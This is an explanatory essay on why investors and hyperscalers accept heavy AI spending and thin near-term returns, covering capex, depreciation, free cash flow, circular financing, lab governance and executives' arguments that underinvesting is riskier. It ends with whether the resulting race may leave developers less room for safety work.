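# Why investors and AI developers give up near-term profit for position, and what the resulting race does to safety

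## Who pays for frontier AI, and what giving up profit means

Frontier AI models are the most capable of their time. Building one takes huge numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. Together, the companies doing this have so far spent far more than their AI products bring in, and investors have covered much of the gap. One common explanation is that executives and investors fear falling behind, so they accept poor returns for now to protect their position. A firm's position is its standing against rivals in models, computing capacity, customers and staff. Some people who accept this explanation also conclude that the resulting race leaves developers less room to make their systems safe.

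### The parties and their money

Frontier labs train the models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and can draw on its profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have no rich parent company, and they rent most of their computing power.

AI developers rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. The main ones are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. These firms buy the chips and build the data centres, partly for their own products and partly for paying tenants. Meta rents nothing to outsiders, as Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, so its chips have to earn back their cost within Meta's own business. For a long time, the five companies paid for their buildings with cash from their businesses. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro,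 Doerr and Rees, 2026) shows that they carried much less debt than other American firms and are now borrowing because their building plans have outgrown that cash.

Some suppliers are investors too. According to Bahure's *The economics of the AI boom*, OpenAI has raised more than $170 billion by selling stakes in itself, including $30 billion from the chip designer Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon. OpenAI has in turn promised to buy from both. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, calls this circular financing. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes chip makers and hyperscalers taking stakes in labs, which then commit to buying chips or computing power for years. A supplier with such a stake can do well from the sales even if the stake itself earns little, but some of the money from those sales is its own investment coming back.

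Venture funds buy stakes in young companies, expecting most to disappoint and a few to return many times the investment. Sovereign funds invest a state's money, and a state may want more from AI than a financial return. Public shareholders own stock that trades on an exchange, often without having chosen it themselves. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, Axios expected most large institutions to "effectively index" the big AI companies, which means holding all of them instead of trying to pick the winner. A saver with a pension fund may well be financing several rivals.

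Lenders get interest but no share of the profits. They include bondholders, banks and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and usually keep the loan until the borrower repays it. In much of this lending, a separate company borrows to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler signs a long lease on it. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS article, calls this "shadow borrowing", because the lease works much like a debt but is largely off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. Private credit funds and insurers supply the money, and banks back the separate company with credit lines.

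### Who decides

Few of these investors have much say over what the companies spend. Anthropic is an extreme case. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the American regulator before selling shares to the public, sets out who holds the votes. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google hold stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as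 allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together.

At some other companies, one person may have enough control to decide to give up near-term profit. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, the journalist Cory Weinberg reports, and Elon Musk holds shares with extra votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, but there too the executives and the board set the budget without a shareholder vote.

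Investors "tolerate" the spending only in the sense that they keep supplying money. Those who lose patience can sell their shares, refuse to buy new ones, or charge more for a loan. Such threats quickly constrain a lab that needs new capital every year, but they may take a long time to constrain a hyperscaler with a large and profitable older business.

### From capped profit to the stock market

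OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By March 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors, including Khosla Ventures and entrepreneur Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Their investment documents opened with a warning that the mission came before their returns. The company had about 100 staff and planned to work on technology first and commercial products later.

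In the announcement, OpenAI also offered to merge with a like-minded organisation, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a competitive race "which would make it hard to prioritize safety". Yet competition may have been a reason for the new structure. Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* cited a Wired report that the change was an effort to keep up with groups such as Google DeepMind. The 100-fold cap applied only to that first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, and by 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the cap as a single-digit multiple.

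In November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and AI became a consumer product and a theme across the stock market. Amazon and Google bought into Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. In October 2025, after 18 months of negotiation involving two state attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the profit cap. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. A nonprofit foundation oversees the company and kept a 26% stake, while Microsoft held 27%.

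AI developers then turned to the stock market. OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing, days after Anthropic had done the same (Barmann, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*, 2026). SpaceX listed that month and Anthropic followed in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI has since postponed its listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). In seven years, the financial risk had spread from a few backers who had agreed in writing that they might get nothing to anyone with an index fund.

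### Cash, profit and a firm that buys servers

Whether these investors are giving anything up depends on what one measures. Suppose a firm pays $60 billion upfront for servers. This is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. The firm's cash falls by $60 billion immediately.

When a firm spends $60 billion on servers, the cash is gone, but its profit doesn't fall by the full amount at once because it still has the servers. Accountants spread the cost over the years they expect the equipment to be useful, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. It reduces profit by $10 billion a year if the servers are expected to last six years, or by $20 billion a year if they are expected to last three.

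Free cash flow is the cash that comes in from running the business minus capital expenditure. In this example, the firm grows and spends more on servers each year, $90 billion in the second year and $120 billion in the third. The table leaves out tax, interest and older equipment, and charges a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
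| Cash from running the business | 70 | 90 | 115 |
| Capital expenditure | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| **Free cash flow** | **10** | **0** | **−5** |
| Depreciation if servers last six years | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| **Profit if servers last six years** | **60** | **65** | **70** |
| Depreciation if servers last three years | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| **Profit if servers last three years** | **50** | **40** | **25** |

The firm's profit rises every year under the six-year assumption, while its cash runs out, but halves under the three-year assumption with the same servers and customers.

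Companies and their critics disagree about this assumption. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, estimates that the largest technology firms will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable, though he thinks the accounting rules can still make the yearly charge a poor guide to future spending. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, argues that both sides are debating the wrong thing, because AI chips physically last seven to nine years but earn most of their money early. An equal charge each year would then overstate profits while the chips are new, even if six years is the right useful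 life. Most important here is Rajgopal's point that an old chip can still work even if the investment in it did not earn enough.

A business has an operating loss when its running costs, including depreciation, exceed its revenue. Labs are more prone to operating losses than hyperscalers, partly because of how they get their computing power. A firm that rents servers under an ordinary service contract has no asset whose cost it can spread over several years, so $60 billion of rent in one year reduces that year's profit by $60 billion. The company that owns the servers may report record earnings from them in the same year.

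Purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity, equipment or energy in later years, do not show up in any of these measures at first. If the invented firm promises to rent $100 billion of capacity over the next five years, neither its cash nor its profit changes on the day it signs. Anthropic has made such commitments totaling hundreds of billions of dollars. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic must pay much of this money however little computing it ends up needing, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

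### When spending counts as a sacrifice

A firm with negative free cash flow has not necessarily given anything up. The managers might have bought the $60 billion of servers for any of three reasons.

Buyers of AI servers might simply expect to earn more from them than they would by investing the money elsewhere. That is ordinary investment, and early losses are part of it, as they are in building a railway. Or they might accept an expected return of 4% when they could get 9% elsewhere, because the servers let them keep customers and researchers who would be hard to win back. In that case, they are giving up profit to hold their position. Or they might expect to lose money and wish that nobody were buying, but buy anyway because their rivals are and they would lose even more by not buying.

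The argument about fear of falling behind applies only to spending meant to hold position or match rivals. Such spending is hard to tell from ordinary investment, since a place near the front may be worth a great deal later. If managers count that future prize (the extra profit or power that goes to whoever leads) as part of the return, almost any purchase can pass as ordinary. A more useful test is to ask what the firm would do if it knew its rivals were about to stop spending. A firm making an ordinary investment would carry on. One that was only matching its rivals would stop too, and one holding position would probably buy less, or buy later.

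Nobody outside can run that test, so the evidence is indirect. The BIS says only that a belief in a few eventual winners "may" partly drive the spending. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models firms competing for a few dominant positions and fits the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. Investment in the model is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and about three times that level when demand responds less to price. But the model assumes a winner-take-most contest, so it cannot show that executives really think that way. "Efficient" here also means best for society as a whole, so a firm can overspend by that measure and still expect a decent return for itself.

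### A claim with three links

The full argument is that investors accept low returns, that this funds a race between developers, and that the race weakens safety. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

Investors may not be knowingly accepting low returns. If they expect enormous profits, they are making an ordinary bet, perhaps a bad one. If long depreciation schedules make profits look higher than they are, some investors may not have noticed how thin the returns are.

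Their money may also matter less to the race than it seems. A hyperscaler with enough of its own cash can keep building even if its shareholders object, and some of the new capacity serves customers who are already paying. Still, the labs talk about rivals when they ask for capital. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company's central plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and it tells prospective shareholders that it will lose to competitors if that plan fails.

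A race need not harm safety if customers avoid unreliable systems or if a common rule holds every frontier developer to the same pace. A lab with no rivals might still be careless. In 2019, OpenAI treated it as obvious that a race would harm safety. Mowshowitz sees some sign of this harm in Anthropic's filing, in which the company favours a slower pace for the whole industry but will not slow down alone.

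If AI turns out to be hugely profitable, nobody will have had to accept low returns, but the race could still damage safety. If investors do lose patience, the labs will not necessarily become more careful, because a lab short of cash might cut its safety work first.

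## How much profit and cash is being given up

So far the hyperscalers have given up a lot of cash but very little operating profit. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier, and equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024. Their combined free cash flow over the latest four quarters was $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. More than half of that fall came between June and September.

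### The third quarter of 2026

| $ billion | Capital expenditure | Change in a year | Free cash flow | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | −33.5 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +30% | +18.6 | about 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| **Together** | **210.2** | **+84%** | **−26.1** | **720–740** |

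The quarterly cash figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, but the companies don't all define these terms the same way. Amazon's $78.7 billion, for instance, includes finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives a lower figure of $75.9 billion.

Amazon's free cash flow has fallen furthest. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported trailing free cash flow of $1.2 billion. By the end of September, Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. Most of the outflow came in the three months to the end of September.

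Some of Alphabet's shortfall has little to do with building data centres. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company put $3.2 billion into inventory during the quarter, as it was starting to sell complete systems built around its own AI chips, and paid a European fine of $5.2 billion. But capital expenditure also more than doubled in a year, and even without the inventory and the fine, free cash flow would have been slightly below zero, down from about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

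Microsoft is the only one of the four with cash left over, partly because it spent less than planned. It had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter, but outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. It cut its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because of the same delays, so the cut doesn't indicate restraint. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

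The other companies' plans also imply a jump in spending at the end of the year. Alphabet must spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the range it has given investors. Meta must spend at least $49 billion, about 40% more than in the third quarter. The four companies' plans for 2026 now total roughly $90 billion more than in January, when the plans of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, together with Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft, added up to about $640 billion.

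The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend a trillion dollars combined. Melissa Otto of S&P Global estimates $1.2 trillion for technology infrastructure as a whole (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Such forecasts have tended to be too low. In January 2026 analysts expected the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, to spend about $485 billion that year, and by July they expected about $730 billion.

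### Why profits have held up

Amazon's operating profit rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion in the quarter when its free cash flow was −$33.5 billion, and its operating margin was the highest in its history. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30%, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports a rise of 21%. Meta's fell 37%, but it would have risen about 11% without nearly $10 billion of legal costs, mostly for a settlement over young people's safety.

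Depreciation accounts for much of the difference between profit and cash. In the quarter, Alphabet deducted $8.4 billion of depreciation from profit but spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, about six times as much. Most of that cost will reduce profits in later years, even if Alphabet stops building or the new data centres attract few customers. Operating profit in late 2026 therefore includes the revenue from servers already in use, but only a small part of the cost of those on order.

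Net profit, the figure after interest, tax and gains or losses on investments, is even harder to interpret, because several hyperscalers own stakes in AI companies. Gains and losses on those stakes have little to do with what it costs to run a data centre or what customers pay to use one. Amazon's net profit for the first quarter of 2026 included a $16.8 billion pre-tax gain on its investments in Anthropic. Alphabet's third-quarter net profit included an $8.7 billion loss on shares it owns, which the analyst Luke Lango traced to its stake in SpaceX. Microsoft's net profit rose 32%, or 18% without the effect of its investment in OpenAI.

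### $1.57 for every new dollar

*AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, Reuters, July 2026) compares the expected growth in cash and capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. On average, analysts expected the five companies to generate about $340 billion more cash before capital expenditure in 2027 than in 2025. They expected capital expenditure to rise by about $534 billion over the same period, or about $1.57 for each extra dollar of cash generated.

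The difference between the two is a more useful measure of the sacrifice. If both forecasts are right, the five companies will have $194 billion less free cash flow in 2027 than in 2025. Free cash flow shrinks whenever the ratio is above one, but a company with a large surplus can sustain that for years. The four largest had a surplus of $209 billion in the year to September 2025. By September 2026, that surplus had fallen by $147 billion. The periods and companies don't match exactly, but most of the fall that analysts had expected over two years seems to have happened in one.

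Amazon's accounts provide actual results, rather than forecasts, for the same calculation. In the year to September 2026, its operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion and its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, so spending rose by about $2.50 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow.

The Reuters figure may also already be too low. Otto estimates that infrastructure spending will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, an increase of nearly $800 billion. That would be more than $2.30 of added spending for each dollar of the same $340 billion in new cash. But Otto may be counting a different group of companies, and forecasts of incoming cash have probably risen since July too.

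A high ratio doesn't prove that the investment is bad, because any company that is building quickly will have one, even if its data centres later pay for themselves several times over. A server bought in December 2027 adds its whole price to that year's spending and almost nothing to that year's income. The gap between spending and income is more worrying the longer it lasts. S&P Global Ratings, which judges how likely companies are to repay their debts, expects six companies (the five hyperscalers and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

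The research firm Arete expects the four largest hyperscalers to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028 and their businesses to generate about $1.2 trillion, leaving a gap of about $600 billion (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). The spending forecast looks low, because this year's plans plus $1 trillion in 2027 would come to more than $1.7 trillion before any spending in 2028.

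### Where the rest of the money comes from

Oracle was the first of the five companies to spend more than its business brought in. Its capital expenditure rose from 47% of operating cash flow in the year to May 2022 to 174% in the year to May 2026, when it spent $55.7 billion and generated $32 billion. Oracle planned to raise between $45 billion and $50 billion by borrowing and selling shares. It is much smaller than the other four and had less surplus cash to use up, so it may be an early example of what will happen to them if their spending keeps growing faster than their cash flow, but it may also just have taken a bigger gamble.

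Alphabet had easier options, the simplest of which was to keep cash it would otherwise have returned to shareholders. In its latest full financial year, its free cash flow still covered its share buybacks and dividends. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought back no shares. Microsoft, which had a surplus, returned $10.2 billion to shareholders that quarter.

Alphabet also sold new shares. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that the company announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion this way, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Existing shareholders paid nothing, but each now owns a smaller part of everything Alphabet earns, including the profits from search advertising, which would have existed without the new data centres.

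Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from new shares and $28.7 billion from bonds in the third quarter. That is more than four times its cash shortfall for the quarter, so it seems to have been raising money for future spending. Cash from the business still covered 82% of the quarter's capital expenditure, so Lango goes too far in writing that Alphabet was "now funding the AI buildout with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". A year earlier, though, cash from the business had covered capital expenditure twice over.

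These figures leave out much of what Alphabet has agreed to pay. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's quarterly report, along with $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet started. The purchase commitments alone are about five times the cash that Alphabet's businesses generated in the year to September. Some of the total is for video rights and for equipment in systems that Alphabet sells to customers, rather than for its own data centres.

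Alphabet has also promised up to $98.5 billion to back other companies' data centres and power equipment. If the tenants of some of those data centres stop paying their rent, Alphabet will have to pay it for them. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts for 2025, put its guarantees at $5.7 billion at the end of that year, but those covered only equipment for future power supplies, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. A guarantee costs nothing as long as the tenant pays, but tenants would be most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, which is also when Alphabet's own data centres would be earning least.

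Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its share is about $8 billion, and other investors are to supply the remaining $33 billion. Meta will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. The BIS calls this kind of arrangement shadow borrowing. Meta's capital expenditure would look considerably higher if it had paid for the buildings itself. Meta is also moving money from its loss-making virtual reality business into AI, and it plans to create a new class of shares.

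Who bears the loss when servers earn little depends on how the company funded them. If it spent its own cash, its shareholders lose what it has already spent. If it used bonds or leases, it must keep paying from its other income. If it issued new shares, it has no such obligation, and the old and new shareholders split the loss. Moving from cash to the other methods lets a company spend more than it earns, but also makes the decision harder to reverse.

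### The labs' losses

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, so the cost reduces their profits straight away. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about three cents for every dollar of sales, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic had made an operating profit the quarter before, and mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

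Anthropic's net loss for the same three months was $23.3 billion, about forty times as large. Most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When a company becomes more valuable, so do the shares it has promised to its lenders, and accounting rules can require it to record the increase as a loss. Recording this loss uses no cash, so the charge didn't pay for chips or researchers. Anthropic's other owners do give something up, because the lenders will end up with a valuable stake. The same rise in Anthropic's value can appear as a gain in Amazon's accounts.

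OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of about $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It was therefore spending about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs. Companies commonly exclude the shares they give to staff, so the full loss may well be larger.

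OpenAI's loss is about the same size as Alphabet's cash shortfall, but Alphabet got buildings and servers for its money, while OpenAI mostly got models, which may be worth a great deal. Part of OpenAI's spending goes on training models that it will sell later, and the loss would be smaller if accountants spread that cost over several years, as they do with servers. But a model can lose its value within months if a rival releases a better one, and it is hard to borrow against. OpenAI has no advertising or software business to cover the loss, so it depends on investors.

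Adding the labs' losses to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to get one figure for the whole industry would count some chips twice. When Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, Microsoft records the purchase as capital expenditure and OpenAI records the rent as a cost.

Anthropic's operating loss of half a billion dollars is a poor measure of how much it has staked on growth. Fortune puts its future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Alphabet's purchase commitments are close to that total, but its third-quarter revenue was $127.6 billion, more than seven times Anthropic's. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal less than two years of revenue for Alphabet and about thirteen years for Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly, and it must keep growing for the company to afford these commitments.

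### What the accounts leave out

None of the hyperscalers consistently reports how much of its capital expenditure is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion for 2026 also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, and some of that will have been for ordinary storage and computing. The yearly change is a better guide to AI spending than the total. Amazon attributes the $94.8 billion increase in its spending on property and equipment primarily to AI.

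The accounts also depend on estimates of how long the equipment will last. Alphabet says that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure was for servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest was for data centres, which it expects to use for seven to forty years. If nearly all of the quarter's $51.4 billion was for technical infrastructure, about $33 billion bought equipment with a six-year life, which will add about $5.6 billion a year to depreciation. If the equipment is useful for only three years, the figure is $11 billion. For a full year of buying at that pace, the shorter life would add about $22 billion a year to depreciation. Alphabet could easily absorb that, since its operating profit is currently about $160 billion a year, but the extra depreciation would add up over several years of purchases.

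About 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure goes to short-lived assets, mainly chips, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Chips start earning sooner than an unfinished building, and a company can cut spending by not replacing them. But Microsoft will have to replace them sooner than buildings to keep the same capacity, so spending that looks like expansion today may become a regular running cost.

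The size of the sacrifice depends on the returns that executives expect, and the accounts contain less information about those than about anything else. Meta has come closest to admitting a loss on an AI product. It told investors that its new Muse model takes a great deal of computing power to run, and that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, so that it can be profitable once revenue has grown. Like most investors, Meta is forecasting a good return after a bad start. The four largest companies plan to spend about $730 billion this year. They would be giving up about $36 billion a year if that spending earned 4% when they could have earned 9% elsewhere, but nothing if it earned 15%. Their cash flow for the third quarter of 2026 would be the same in either case.

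## Why executives treat spending too little as the greater danger

Executives rarely tell investors what return they expect from AI. More often they compare the consequences of building too much and too little, and conclude that they would rather waste money than risk losing their place in the most important technology of their time.

### What the executives have argued

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts on an earnings call in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to NBC DFW, a Texas television station. The largest hyperscalers were then spending about a third as much as they do now. Pichai granted that Alphabet might be spending too much, but said the infrastructure would be "widely useful for us" even if it overbuilt. Mark Zuckerberg said in the same week that many companies might well be overbuilding,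 but that they were still making a rational decision. A company that fell behind, he said, would be "out of position" for the next 10 to 15 years.

In September 2025, after pledging that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*). His example was a company that builds as if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) were five years away, and then finds that it is possible in three. In the same interview he called a collapse in AI investment "definitely a possibility", citing railways and the dot-com boom (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*).

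On a call in October 2026, an analyst asked Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, about the capital expenditure his growth plans would require. Jassy replied that spreading it over 25 years might be more convenient, but "that's not the world that we live in", as quoted by Fitzgerald. He also said that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead in cloud computing, according to 鲍.

These arguments differ. Jassy's rests largely on customers who are already asking for capacity. In a 2026 statement, Amazon denied spending "on a hunch" and said that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the year's cloud investment. OpenAI alone had promised more than $100 billion. By February 2026 Pichai, too, was pointing to surging demand for Google's cloud as evidence that the spending made sense, though he also described a build-out "10 times faster" than earlier industrial revolutions (Nolan,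 2026, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense*). Amazon and Alphabet would still have customers waiting for capacity even if their rivals stopped building.

Meta has no such tenants, so Zuckerberg's case depends much more on a forecast. In the podcast interview *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he recalled the decision at the end of 2025 to spend "$100 billion, $200 billion" before anyone had seen the models the money was meant to produce. He asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether it would work. Wang said this was not clear at all, according to *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026), but Meta went ahead. Zuckerberg gave the figure offhand, and no filing contains a matching total.

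### How much spare capacity makes sense

Operations researchers use a standard rule, called the newsvendor rule, for buying before demand is known. It is named after a seller who must order the day's papers before seeing how many people want one. AI builders face a similar problem with a much longer wait. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Amazon has planned its capital expenditure for the next eight to ten quarters and expects much of what it builds in 2026 to bring in revenue only in 2027 and 2028.

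Suppose a company is deciding whether to add one more unit of capacity. If demand turns out to be below what it already has, the extra unit sits idle and the company loses the cost of a spare unit. If demand turns out to be higher, the extra unit saves it the cost of being a unit short. The company should keep adding units as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected loss, and the two are equal when:

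chance that capacity covers demand = cost of a unit short ÷ (cost of a unit short + cost of a unit spare)

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 30 units. If a shortage and a surplus cost the same, the right-hand side is one half, so the company should build 20 units. If a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus, the right-hand side is four fifths, and the company should build 26.

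| Cost of a unit short, compared with a unit spare | Units to build | Chance of spare capacity | Average units spare | Average units short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 14 | 20% | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Equal | 20 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Four times | 26 | 80% | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Nine times | 28 | 90% | 8.1 | 0.1 |

If a spare unit costs 1 and a missing unit costs 4, a company is right to build 26 units rather than 20, because its average loss will be 8 instead of 12.5. It will still have spare capacity four times in five, and on average about a quarter of what it built will sit idle. Idle data centres in 2028 would therefore not prove that executives made a mistake in 2026.

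But this also makes the executives' argument hard to refute, because a high enough cost of spending too little, relative to the cost of spending too much, would justify almost any amount of idle capacity. "Dramatically greater" could mean three times or thirty. It is more useful to ask what the executives had reason to believe about the two costs when they placed the orders.

The surplus implied by the rule has not appeared so far. Jassy says customers take Amazon's new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. Either demand has been near the top of what the builders thought possible, or they have built less than they should have by their own argument. Pichai's 2024 judgement looks good by this measure.

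Some of that demand, though, comes from labs that pay with investors' money, including money from the hyperscalers themselves. The rule treats demand as independent of the builder. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, Amazon could lose a large customer and much of the value of its stake at the same time. Dina notes that the International Monetary Fund calls this wrong-way risk. A spare unit would also be worth least then, because other builders would have spare units too.

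### What a shortage costs

The profit lost on missed sales isn't enough alone to justify building 26 units. If a company spends $60 a year on capacity for every $100 of sales it can support, an idle unit costs the company $60 and a missed sale costs it $40 in profit. The rule then gives a target of 40%, or 18 units, which is below the middle of the range.

The company in the example may also be able to cover a shortage by renting. Jassy says that cloud providers who use neoclouds, smaller firms that rent out AI chips, have operating margins about 35 percentage points worse than those with long leases on data centres. At that price, renting would cost the company about $35 more for each $100 of sales, and it should build only about 17 units. Anthropic has paid such a premium for short-term computing power. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an advisory firm's reading of Anthropic's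 filing, puts these purchases at $5.0 billion in one quarter.

A high-margin business would get a higher target, but a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus only if each dollar of sales earns 80 cents of profit, or if the company loses something more lasting than the sale. For example, customers might build their systems around a rival's product and stay with it, or researchers might leave for a lab with more chips. The executives' case depends mostly on these lasting losses.

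### Whether a latecomer can catch up

Having the top-ranked model has not recently given a developer a lasting lead. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in its index on October 28, 2026, when the model was open only to selected users (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind.

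Meta's recovery took longer. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 4 models had a lukewarm reception in April 2025 and that the company released Muse Wonder, which it calls frontier-class, about 18 months later. By then its Muse app had already topped Apple's free-app chart. But Meta had to rebuild its research team, and its capital expenditure is set to roughly double this year from $72.2 billion in 2025. A company with less money might not have recovered.

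Jassy doubts that early leaders in models will keep their place. He told analysts that people always assume customers will use only whatever leads early on, "and it's never the case". His example was TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI, which many people expected to dominate before a competitor, PyTorch, overtook it. Within two or three years, he expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of customers' work. Amazon would benefit from that outcome because it sells access to many companies' models. But his view is somewhat at odds with the claim that Amazon must invest now to keep its own lead, unless the position worth defending is in data centres rather than in models.

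The AI companies that keep overtaking each other at the top all have enormous computing capacity, or contracts for it. Their changes of rank suggest that a company with plenty of chips can survive a weak model, but they are poor evidence about what would happen to a company that stopped buying chips for two years. The makers of open-weight models are better evidence if, as seems likely, most of them have much less computing power. They stay within months of the leaders, though being months behind might matter more if the leaders' models began to speed up the leaders' own research.

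Waiting has some value, since better chips would help a latecomer whether demand is strong or weak, but a company can't count on low prices in the years when it most needs to catch up. When demand is strong, it may have to pay extra for capacity, as Anthropic did. A crash would put used equipment on the market, and a rich company that had waited could buy it. Zuckerberg has observed that past booms bankrupted some builders and left valuable assets behind. But capacity is likely to be cheapest after demand has disappointed, when a latecomer has less use for it.

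Meta has another reason not to rely on buying later. *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* (Wallace, 2026) connects Meta's AI spending to the years when it depended on Apple's platform. Meta wants its Muse agents to shop for their users. It could build them on a rented model, but the model's owner could raise the price, restrict what the agents may do or launch a competing product. Falling behind could therefore hurt Meta even if several excellent models were for sale.

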